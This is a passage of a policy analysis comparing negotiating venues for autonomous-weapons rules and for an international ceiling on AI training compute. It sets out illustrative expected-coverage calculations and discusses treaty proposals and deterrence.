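But for less powerful states, a new forum may be the only way around a veto, as it was for landmines. An early example in AI began in 2018, when Canada and France proposed an international panel on the technology. The G7 rejected the idea in 2019, with the United States opposed, and the negotiations moved to the OECD. The move saved the project and brought in the United States, which was among the 15 members that launched the Global Partnership on AI in 2020. However, Roberts and colleagues found that the partnership had made little progress on meaningful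 governance.

Mexico's resolution on nuclear command had the opposite result, producing a broad text that no nuclear-armed state supported. Before moving an agreement, an official should therefore compare how strict the new rule is likely to be and which states it would cover. A move that produces a weaker rule for fewer states is mostly a way to avoid obligations. A stricter rule for fewer states may be worthwhile, depending on how much those states can achieve by themselves.

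### The choice on autonomous weapons

The CCW's review conference in November 2026 kept the autonomous weapons talks under the consensus rule until the end of 2028. Supporters of binding rules can stay in those talks, use another procedure within the CCW, or take the issue outside the CCW, as Løvold urged.

The case for staying in the present talks depends on who attends. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, points out that the CCW is one of the few places where major powers still discuss arms control, and that rules without them would have limited effect. Just Security's *Expert Backgrounder*, by a former member of the US delegation, adds that the group's agreed reports could eventually feed into customary law, which binds states through their general practice. The talks also have a text that many governments support as a basis for negotiation, as Automated Decision Research's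 *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) records.

The argument against staying in the current venue is that the states with a veto have the least reason to hurry. Human Rights Watch criticized the veto rule and the same objecting states in 2022, and it also blamed the lack of a deadline. The new mandate has an end date, but states could again let the date pass and renew the talks.

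Any party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) can propose a new protocol, as UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, explains. According to Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), the UN must then convene a negotiating conference open to all states if a majority, at least 65 of the 128 parties, agrees. The campaign had counted 66 parties ready to negotiate from the group's text, so losing two of them would leave supporters short of a majority.

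That majority may not hold, because the 42 states that were ready to negotiate in 2025 had endorsed the draft as it stood then, and the group has since weakened it. Even if a conference began, Russia could argue that it could still veto the final protocol. The convention requires states to adopt new protocols in the same manner as the original treaty, which they adopted by consensus in 1980.

Moving the talks on autonomous weapons to the UN General Assembly would bring in more than 60 UN members outside the CCW. The Assembly could consider human rights and the risk of escalation as well as the laws of war, and it could set up a conference that decides by a two-thirds vote, as it did for the nuclear ban. Support for action there is broad. Minor (2024), in *Opportunities after the UNGA Resolution on Autonomous Weapons*, reports 166 votes for a resolution in December 2024, and Løvold (2026),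 in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reports 163 for another in October 2026.

Those votes do not show that 163 governments would start treaty talks over American and Russian objections. States that wanted to keep the subject in the CCW got the informal talks under the 2024 resolution limited to two days, according to Minor. The subject could also grow. Just Security reports that talks on military AI in Geneva in June 2026 could lead to a single UN process for all military AI, including software that recommends targets to humans, which the CCW draft leaves out. SIPRI warns that such a broad agenda could reopen the question of what an autonomous weapon is, after years of work on a definition.

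**Starting a treaty among willing states** would probably be the fastest way to obtain strict rules. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to finish a CCW protocol in 25 days of talks in 2027 (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). All except Panama know how to run a treaty process among willing states, because each belonged to the core group for at least one of the mine, cluster munition and nuclear treaties. Austria, Ireland and Mexico belonged to all three core groups.

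However, mines are a weaker precedent for autonomous weapons because the two differ in important ways. Many armies could give up mines without losing much, while autonomous weapons are becoming more useful. Autonomous weapons are also harder to define, because autonomy depends on a combination of sensors, software and weapons. Compliance is harder to verify than with mines, which inspectors can count in a warehouse, because a software update could turn a permitted drone into a forbidden one. *Expert Backgrounder* also warns that separate rules could make it harder for NATO armies to operate together. The cluster munition treaty eased that problem by letting its members join operations with non-members, though critics thought this too permissive.

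One rough way to compare a separate treaty with a CCW protocol is to multiply the earlier measure (the strictness of the rule, from 0 to 10, times the share of weapons it covers) by the chance of success. Suppose a separate treaty has an 80 percent chance, a strictness of 8 and a 15 percent share, for a score of 0.96. A CCW protocol with a strictness of 4 and a 90 percent share would need about a 27 percent chance to match it. If the separate treaty attracted enough producers to cover 30 percent of the weapons, the protocol would need about a 53 percent chance. The treaty's supporters should therefore spend more effort on recruiting states that make or buy these weapons than on adding signatures from states that have none.

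The calculation leaves out a treaty's effect on non-members. Some may change their behaviour to avoid criticism, as Human Rights Watch says happened with cluster munitions, but the war in Ukraine suggests that officials should not rely on this.

### When to move

States do not have to choose between a treaty and doing nothing, as Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* argues. They can agree on how to test weapons or train operators while the legal talks continue, and they can prepare a separate treaty without leaving the CCW. The best plan is to take part fully in the 2027 sessions, write a complete treaty text alongside them, and decide at the CCW's annual meeting late that year.

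Waiting until then would lose little time. The mine treaty was adopted just under a year after its process began and took effect roughly 18 months later. The cluster munition treaty took about 15 months to adopt and roughly another 26 to take effect. At those speeds, a process that began in January 2028 would bring a treaty into force between mid-2030 and mid-2031, still earlier than the late 2031 estimate for a CCW protocol adopted at the end of 2028. Waiting for the present mandate to expire would add another year.

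Supporters can judge by then whether to move from evidence that outsiders can also see.

| What to check by late 2027 | Reason to stay | Reason to move |
|---|---|---|
| The draft text | It includes a prohibition or a firm duty of human control | It only restates existing law |
| Russian and American instructions | Both delegations can accept a binding instrument | Either rules one out, or Russia still cannot agree to negotiate |
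| Commitment to a separate treaty | Governments support the idea but will not sign a pledge | At least 50 sign a pledge to finish a treaty by a fixed date |
| States that make or buy the weapons | Almost none would join | Several would join, including some with recent combat experience |
| Practical arrangements | Nobody offers to host or pay | A host offers a voting rule, a budget and help for poorer delegations |

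Supporters should move to a separate treaty if the CCW draft is blocked and the treaty has a host, a pledge and some producers behind it. A blocked draft alone does not justify leaving, because a separate process that attracts few states could fail more publicly than the CCW. Supporters who move should still attend the CCW and decide in advance whether they would accept weaker rules there for states outside their treaty. Otherwise they may repeat the 2011 dispute and leave the largest military powers with no new rules.

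## A worked choice: where to negotiate a limit on the largest AI training runs

A government that wants to slow the development of the most powerful AI could propose a ceiling on the computing used to train any one model. This is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single calculation by a chip. Suppose the ceiling equals the computing used in the largest training run any company finished before the talks began, and an official has two years to reach agreement. The official could seek a deal between the United States and China, a deal among about ten states with large data centres or chip industries, or a treaty at the United Nations.

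### What published proposals say about the venue

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed draft treaty, which begins with two states. The paper was written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for runs above 10²² FLOP. Some existing models already exceed the 10²⁴ ceiling, including DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

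The draft puts the United States and China in charge because neither could pause alone for long. Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause, and that the next competitor would probably overtake both countries a couple of years into a joint pause. The treaty is meant to include nearly every state eventually, but its Executive Council would start with only the United States and China. The Council would act by consensus, and either member could veto decisions by the technical staff.

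The two vetoes make it easy to change the rules when both governments agree, but they weaken enforcement. An inspection of a suspicious site needs the Council's consensus, so either country could block an inspection on its own territory. The other country would have to rely on inspectors already in declared data centres, on whistleblowers and on its spies.

A common objection is that a country outside the treaty could build superintelligence while the members held back. MIRI answers that the members would control almost all production of advanced chips, and that they could offer newcomers access to supervised computing and ban imports of AI services from countries that stayed out. This answer is convincing for projects that need thousands of new chips, but less so for new training methods, since Scher and colleagues concede that some of that research might need only a few people and ordinary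 hardware.

MacCarthy and Schonander would postpone any limits until technical exchanges have restored some trust. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official whom they cite, wants the talks to put some constraints on Chinese AI and modest ones on American AI.

Others prefer a treaty for all states. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) borrows from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention to design a worldwide moratorium, and the campaign group PauseAI wants leaders to agree on a treaty at a summit. *US China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty* proposes that the American and Chinese presidents sign first, with limits that apply only when models come close to posing a global threat, and expects other countries to follow. *International AI Institutions* notes that American policy has been shifting towards non-binding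 agreements, which is a problem for any treaty.

Middle powers could also start without either leader. Under one plan, a treaty would take effect once its members accounted for at least 20 percent of world GDP and 20 percent of world population. Members would restrict trade in AI hardware and services with outsiders and punish forbidden research in agreed steps, up to full economic isolation. In extreme cases they would claim a right of self-defence. The population condition is harder to meet than the economic one. The European Union, Japan and Britain produce about a quarter of world GDP but have only about 8 percent of the world's people, so they would need India or several other populous countries to join.

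Critics of this plan say Washington could press members to leave one at a time, and that a superpower expecting superintelligence within a few years would accept enormous economic losses to get it first. Forethought, a research group, gives middle powers nearly the opposite advice, which is to help the United States against China and bargain while Washington still needs them.

The newest proposals mostly concern Washington and Beijing. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) suggests a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes that would work without trust. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that China will reject any deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that Washington should use the threat of throttling China to win a deal that slows both countries. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and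 Kelly, 2026) argues that independent auditors could check whether companies comply with limits on how they develop and deploy frontier models.

A ceiling on each training run partly meets Salib's concern, because Chinese developers could catch up to it. That makes the ceiling easier for Beijing to accept and harder for Washington, which would give up part of its lead. American companies would still have more chips and could train more models at the permitted size.

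### Deterrence instead of an agreement

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that major powers would restrain each other by threat, because each would sabotage a rival's AI project before it let the rival gain an overwhelming advantage. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Each government would watch for dangerous projects, especially ones in which AI systems design their successors without human help. It would threaten the rival and, if threats failed, disrupt the project with cyberattacks or even missiles.

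In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend deterrence partly on practical grounds. They argue that the largest data centres are too big and hot to put underground easily, that most AI laboratories have weak security, and that powerful states could interrupt the supply of chips for months or years.

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) replies that governments cannot see their rivals' progress well enough. DeepSeek-R1 surprised senior American officials because it owed much to better methods, which are harder to observe than chips and data centres. False alarms would be common if real breakthroughs were rare. Suppose a rival has a 5 percent chance of nearing a breakthrough in a given year, and spies raise the alarm in 80 percent of real cases and 10 percent of harmless ones. Only about 30 percent of alarms would be real.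 Each side would also have a reason to attack first, because it would know that the other might attack on a false alarm.

Another objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote from RAND researchers, is that a state loses its AI project whether it stops voluntarily or is attacked, so the threat gives it little reason to stop. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that threats would still slow a determined rival, because it would have to spend heavily on protection. But deterrence requires laboratory security to stay within a narrow range. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that laboratories must be secure enough to keep models from criminals and terrorists, yet open enough for a rival government to watch and sabotage them.

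Two RAND proposals avoid threats of sabotage. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States prepare for whatever course advanced AI takes, without trying to win the race or restrict its pace.

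The treaty route does not remove the threat of force either. According to MIRI's *Summary*, the draft treaty recognises a right to carry out narrow cyber and military operations against facilities developing superintelligence if other methods fail. Conversely, Hendrycks and Khoja expect deterrence to lead towards verified agreements.

How much a state needs to know about its rival depends on what it expects to gain by racing. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out the usual case for racing as a game in which each state gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0, so each state does better by racing whatever the other does. The paper rejects this picture, arguing that racing raises the risk of catastrophe and that winning may not bring domination. Suppose these drawbacks reduce only the payoff from racing alone,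 from 4 to 2.5. If a state believes with probability *q* that its rival will hold back, holding back is worth 3*q*, and racing is worth 2.5*q* + 2(1 − *q*). Holding back is the better choice once *q* reaches 80 percent. A limit on training runs therefore needs monitoring good enough to give both governments that much confidence in each other's restraint.

### Estimating the three routes

The group of ten consists of the United States, China, Britain, France, India, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates. Taiwan could follow the rules without signing, as it does with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The UN treaty counts as agreed only if both leaders accept it. Multiplying the first three rows of the table gives the expected coverage. All the inputs are illustrative.

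| | US–China deal | Group of ten | UN treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of agreement within two years | 10% | 6% | 1.5% |
| Share of relevant computing covered | 90% | 97% | 99% |
| Share of commitments kept | 60% | 80% | 70% |
| **Expected coverage** | **5.4%** | **4.7%** | **1.0%** |
| Added risk of serious escalation | 0.5 points | 1 point | 0.2 points |

A US–China deal is unlikely because the two governments have already had a good opportunity to agree on limits and did not. Before their September 2026 summit, worries about catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). The leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies had also just made commitments on a slowdown (Atlantic Council, *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity*, 2026). The summit still produced only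 a dialogue and an incident channel.

The chance is not zero, though. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Trump said on 20 November that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails". Days earlier *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, had warned that AI could threaten human survival, although it did not call for a slowdown. In an October poll quoted in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026), 64 percent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. But Ng reports that the dispute over AI chips and export controls was still unresolved after Shenzhen.

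The chances for the group and the UN start from the same 10 percent. If each of the group's eight other members independently had a 94 percent chance of accepting, all eight would accept about 60 percent of the time, which gives the group a 6 percent chance. The UN figure assumes that two leaders willing to accept a ceiling would have a 15 percent chance of accepting one there in time, given Washington's opposition to global regulation.

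Coverage should be measured by the share of computing in data centres large enough to break the ceiling. The 90 percent comes from the UN panel's figures for known clusters. The other eight members of the group probably hold most of the rest, and a few states might stay out of a UN treaty.

Compliance would be lowest in the US–China deal because inspectors would lack full records of where chips had gone. The group of ten includes the main suppliers, which could provide those records. Inspectors under a UN treaty could use the records too, but more governments could delay the response to a violation.

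Serious escalation means sabotage of data centres, armed conflict or a near-total halt in trade between major powers. The group of ten has the highest figure because it could deny chips to outsiders, and China has retaliated mainly against such measures. A UN treaty would exclude almost no countries.

These percentages are small mainly because agreement is unlikely. If the US–China deal went ahead, it would restrain 54 percent of the relevant computing. A UN treaty without the US and China would be easier to get, but with a 15 percent chance of agreement, 5 percent coverage and 90 percent compliance, it would add only 0.7 percentage points to the UN total.

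### Where the preferred route changes

The US–China deal leads the group of ten by so little that a small change would reverse their order. If each of the eight other members were 96 percent likely to accept instead of 94 percent, the group would move ahead. The UN treaty is much further behind. Its chance of agreement would have to rise from 1.5 percent to almost 8 percent to match the US–China deal.

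The next table changes one set of inputs at a time, in the order US–China, group of ten, UN.

| Test | New inputs | US–China deal | Group of ten | UN treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | None | **5.4%** | 4.7% | 1.0% |
| Faster spread of capability | Coverage of 60%, 80% and 97% | 3.6% | **3.8%** | 1.0% |
| Poor detection | Commitments kept of 30%, 60% and 40% | 2.7% | **3.5%** | 0.6% |
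| One-year deadline | Chance of agreement of 5%, 1.5% and 0.1% | **2.7%** | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| Hostile outsiders | Added risk of 2, 5 and 0.2 points | 5.4% | 4.7% | 1.0% |

Capability would spread faster if training became more efficient. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that needs 90,000 chips today would need 10,000 in two years, a number more countries could supply. A ceiling meant to block a fixed capability would have to fall at the same rate, so smaller data centres would be able to exceed it and the two leaders' share of the relevant total would shrink. The group of ten becomes the better choice once that share falls below about 78 percent, if the group still covers 97 percent.

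Poor detection changes the preferred route only if it reduces compliance proportionally more in the US–China deal than in the group. With 80 percent compliance in the group, the preferred route changes if compliance in the US–China deal falls below about 52 percent. That could happen if smuggling grew and the supplier states refused to share their records.

A shorter deadline favours two states, because eight more governments need time to approve a text.

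A hostile reaction from outsiders doesn't change the expected coverage, but it raises the risk of escalation. The best choice then depends on how many points of coverage an official would give up to avoid one point of escalation risk. Under the starting estimates, the US–China deal is best up to 10.8 points, and above that no agreement is better. If outsiders are hostile, the UN treaty becomes the best choice at about 2.4 points and no agreement at about 5.2. A moderately cautious official should therefore prefer the UN treaty if outsiders are likely to react badly.

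### Starting with two states and adding the others

The official can also combine routes. Suppose the United States and China agree first and then invite the other eight, which have the same 60 percent chance of joining in time. If they join, the ceiling restrains 78 percent of the relevant computing, and if they do not, it still restrains 54 percent. The expected coverage is:

0.10 × (0.6 × 0.776 + 0.4 × 0.54) ≈ 6.8%

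That is higher than any single route. The others might be less likely to join because they would already benefit from the leaders' restraint, but the figure stays above 6 percent even if the chance that they join drops to 30 percent. If talk of expansion cut the chance of a US–China deal from 10 percent to below about 8 percent, the plan would lose its advantage, and the official would do better to leave the others out of the initial talks.

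### What the calculation leaves out

The share of commitments kept can be misleading, because some members have far more computing power than others. If the United States were the only one of the ten states not to comply, the compliance rate would be 90 percent, but the ceiling would restrain only about 22 percent of the computing power. Members' decisions to comply are also linked, since China would probably stop complying if it caught the United States cheating. An average compliance rate of 60 percent may therefore mean a 60 percent chance that the ceiling works and a 40 percent chance that it collapses.

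Some harms cannot sensibly be traded against coverage. Scher and colleagues believe that one superintelligence built anywhere could kill everyone, which would make this a weakest-link problem. A war between nuclear powers could be almost as bad. One approach is to set a maximum acceptable risk, then compare coverage only among the routes below it. If the maximum were half a point, the official would rule out the group of ten before looking at its coverage.

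Talks also change the inputs to the choice. Companies that expect a ceiling have a reason to start larger runs before it applies, so the example bases the ceiling on runs that finished before the talks. The threat of throttling that Salib describes could make China more willing to agree, but it could also provoke retaliation before there is a deal. Even unsuccessful talks might be useful if the two sides learned to inspect a data centre together.

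The added risk of escalation in the table is also relative to what would happen without an agreement, assumed to be roughly the present rivalry. If two governments would instead be preparing to sabotage each other's data centres, a deal could reduce the risk.

### Evidence to collect before deciding

The official should first ask the eight other states privately what they would want in return for joining, starting with Taiwan and the Netherlands. Their answers could help the official choose between the first two routes, since the group of ten becomes the better choice if the chance that all eight will join is above about 70 percent. Firm conditions, such as guaranteed access to computing or help with the cost of inspections, are better evidence that a state will join than statements of general support.

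American and Chinese negotiators may not have authority to discuss a ceiling. If either delegation is authorized only to exchange testing methods, 10 percent is too high an estimate of the chance of a deal within two years. The presidents' planned December meeting in Miami gives both delegations an early chance to ask for wider instructions.

Trials could show how well inspectors detect forbidden runs. Two friendly governments could let each other's experts hide small training runs among ordinary work in a data centre, then count how many the inspectors found. With 50 hidden runs and a true detection rate of 80 percent, the margin of error would be about 11 percentage points. In half the trials, inspectors should work without the suppliers' chip records, since those records are the main reason to expect better compliance in the larger group.

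The official also needs a current count of data centres outside the United States and China that could exceed the ceiling, including those under construction. The estimate that computing needs fall to a third each year comes from research published in 2024, so specialists should update it with recent models. If the two countries' share is likely to fall below 78 percent while the agreement is in force, the larger group is probably worth the extra time.

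Finally, diplomats should ask Russia and other likely outsiders how they would respond to a ceiling, and separately how they would respond if the agreement's members refused to sell them chips. If the refusal would provoke them but the ceiling would not, the founders could leave export controls out of the agreement, but they would then need another way to stop outsiders from training above the ceiling.
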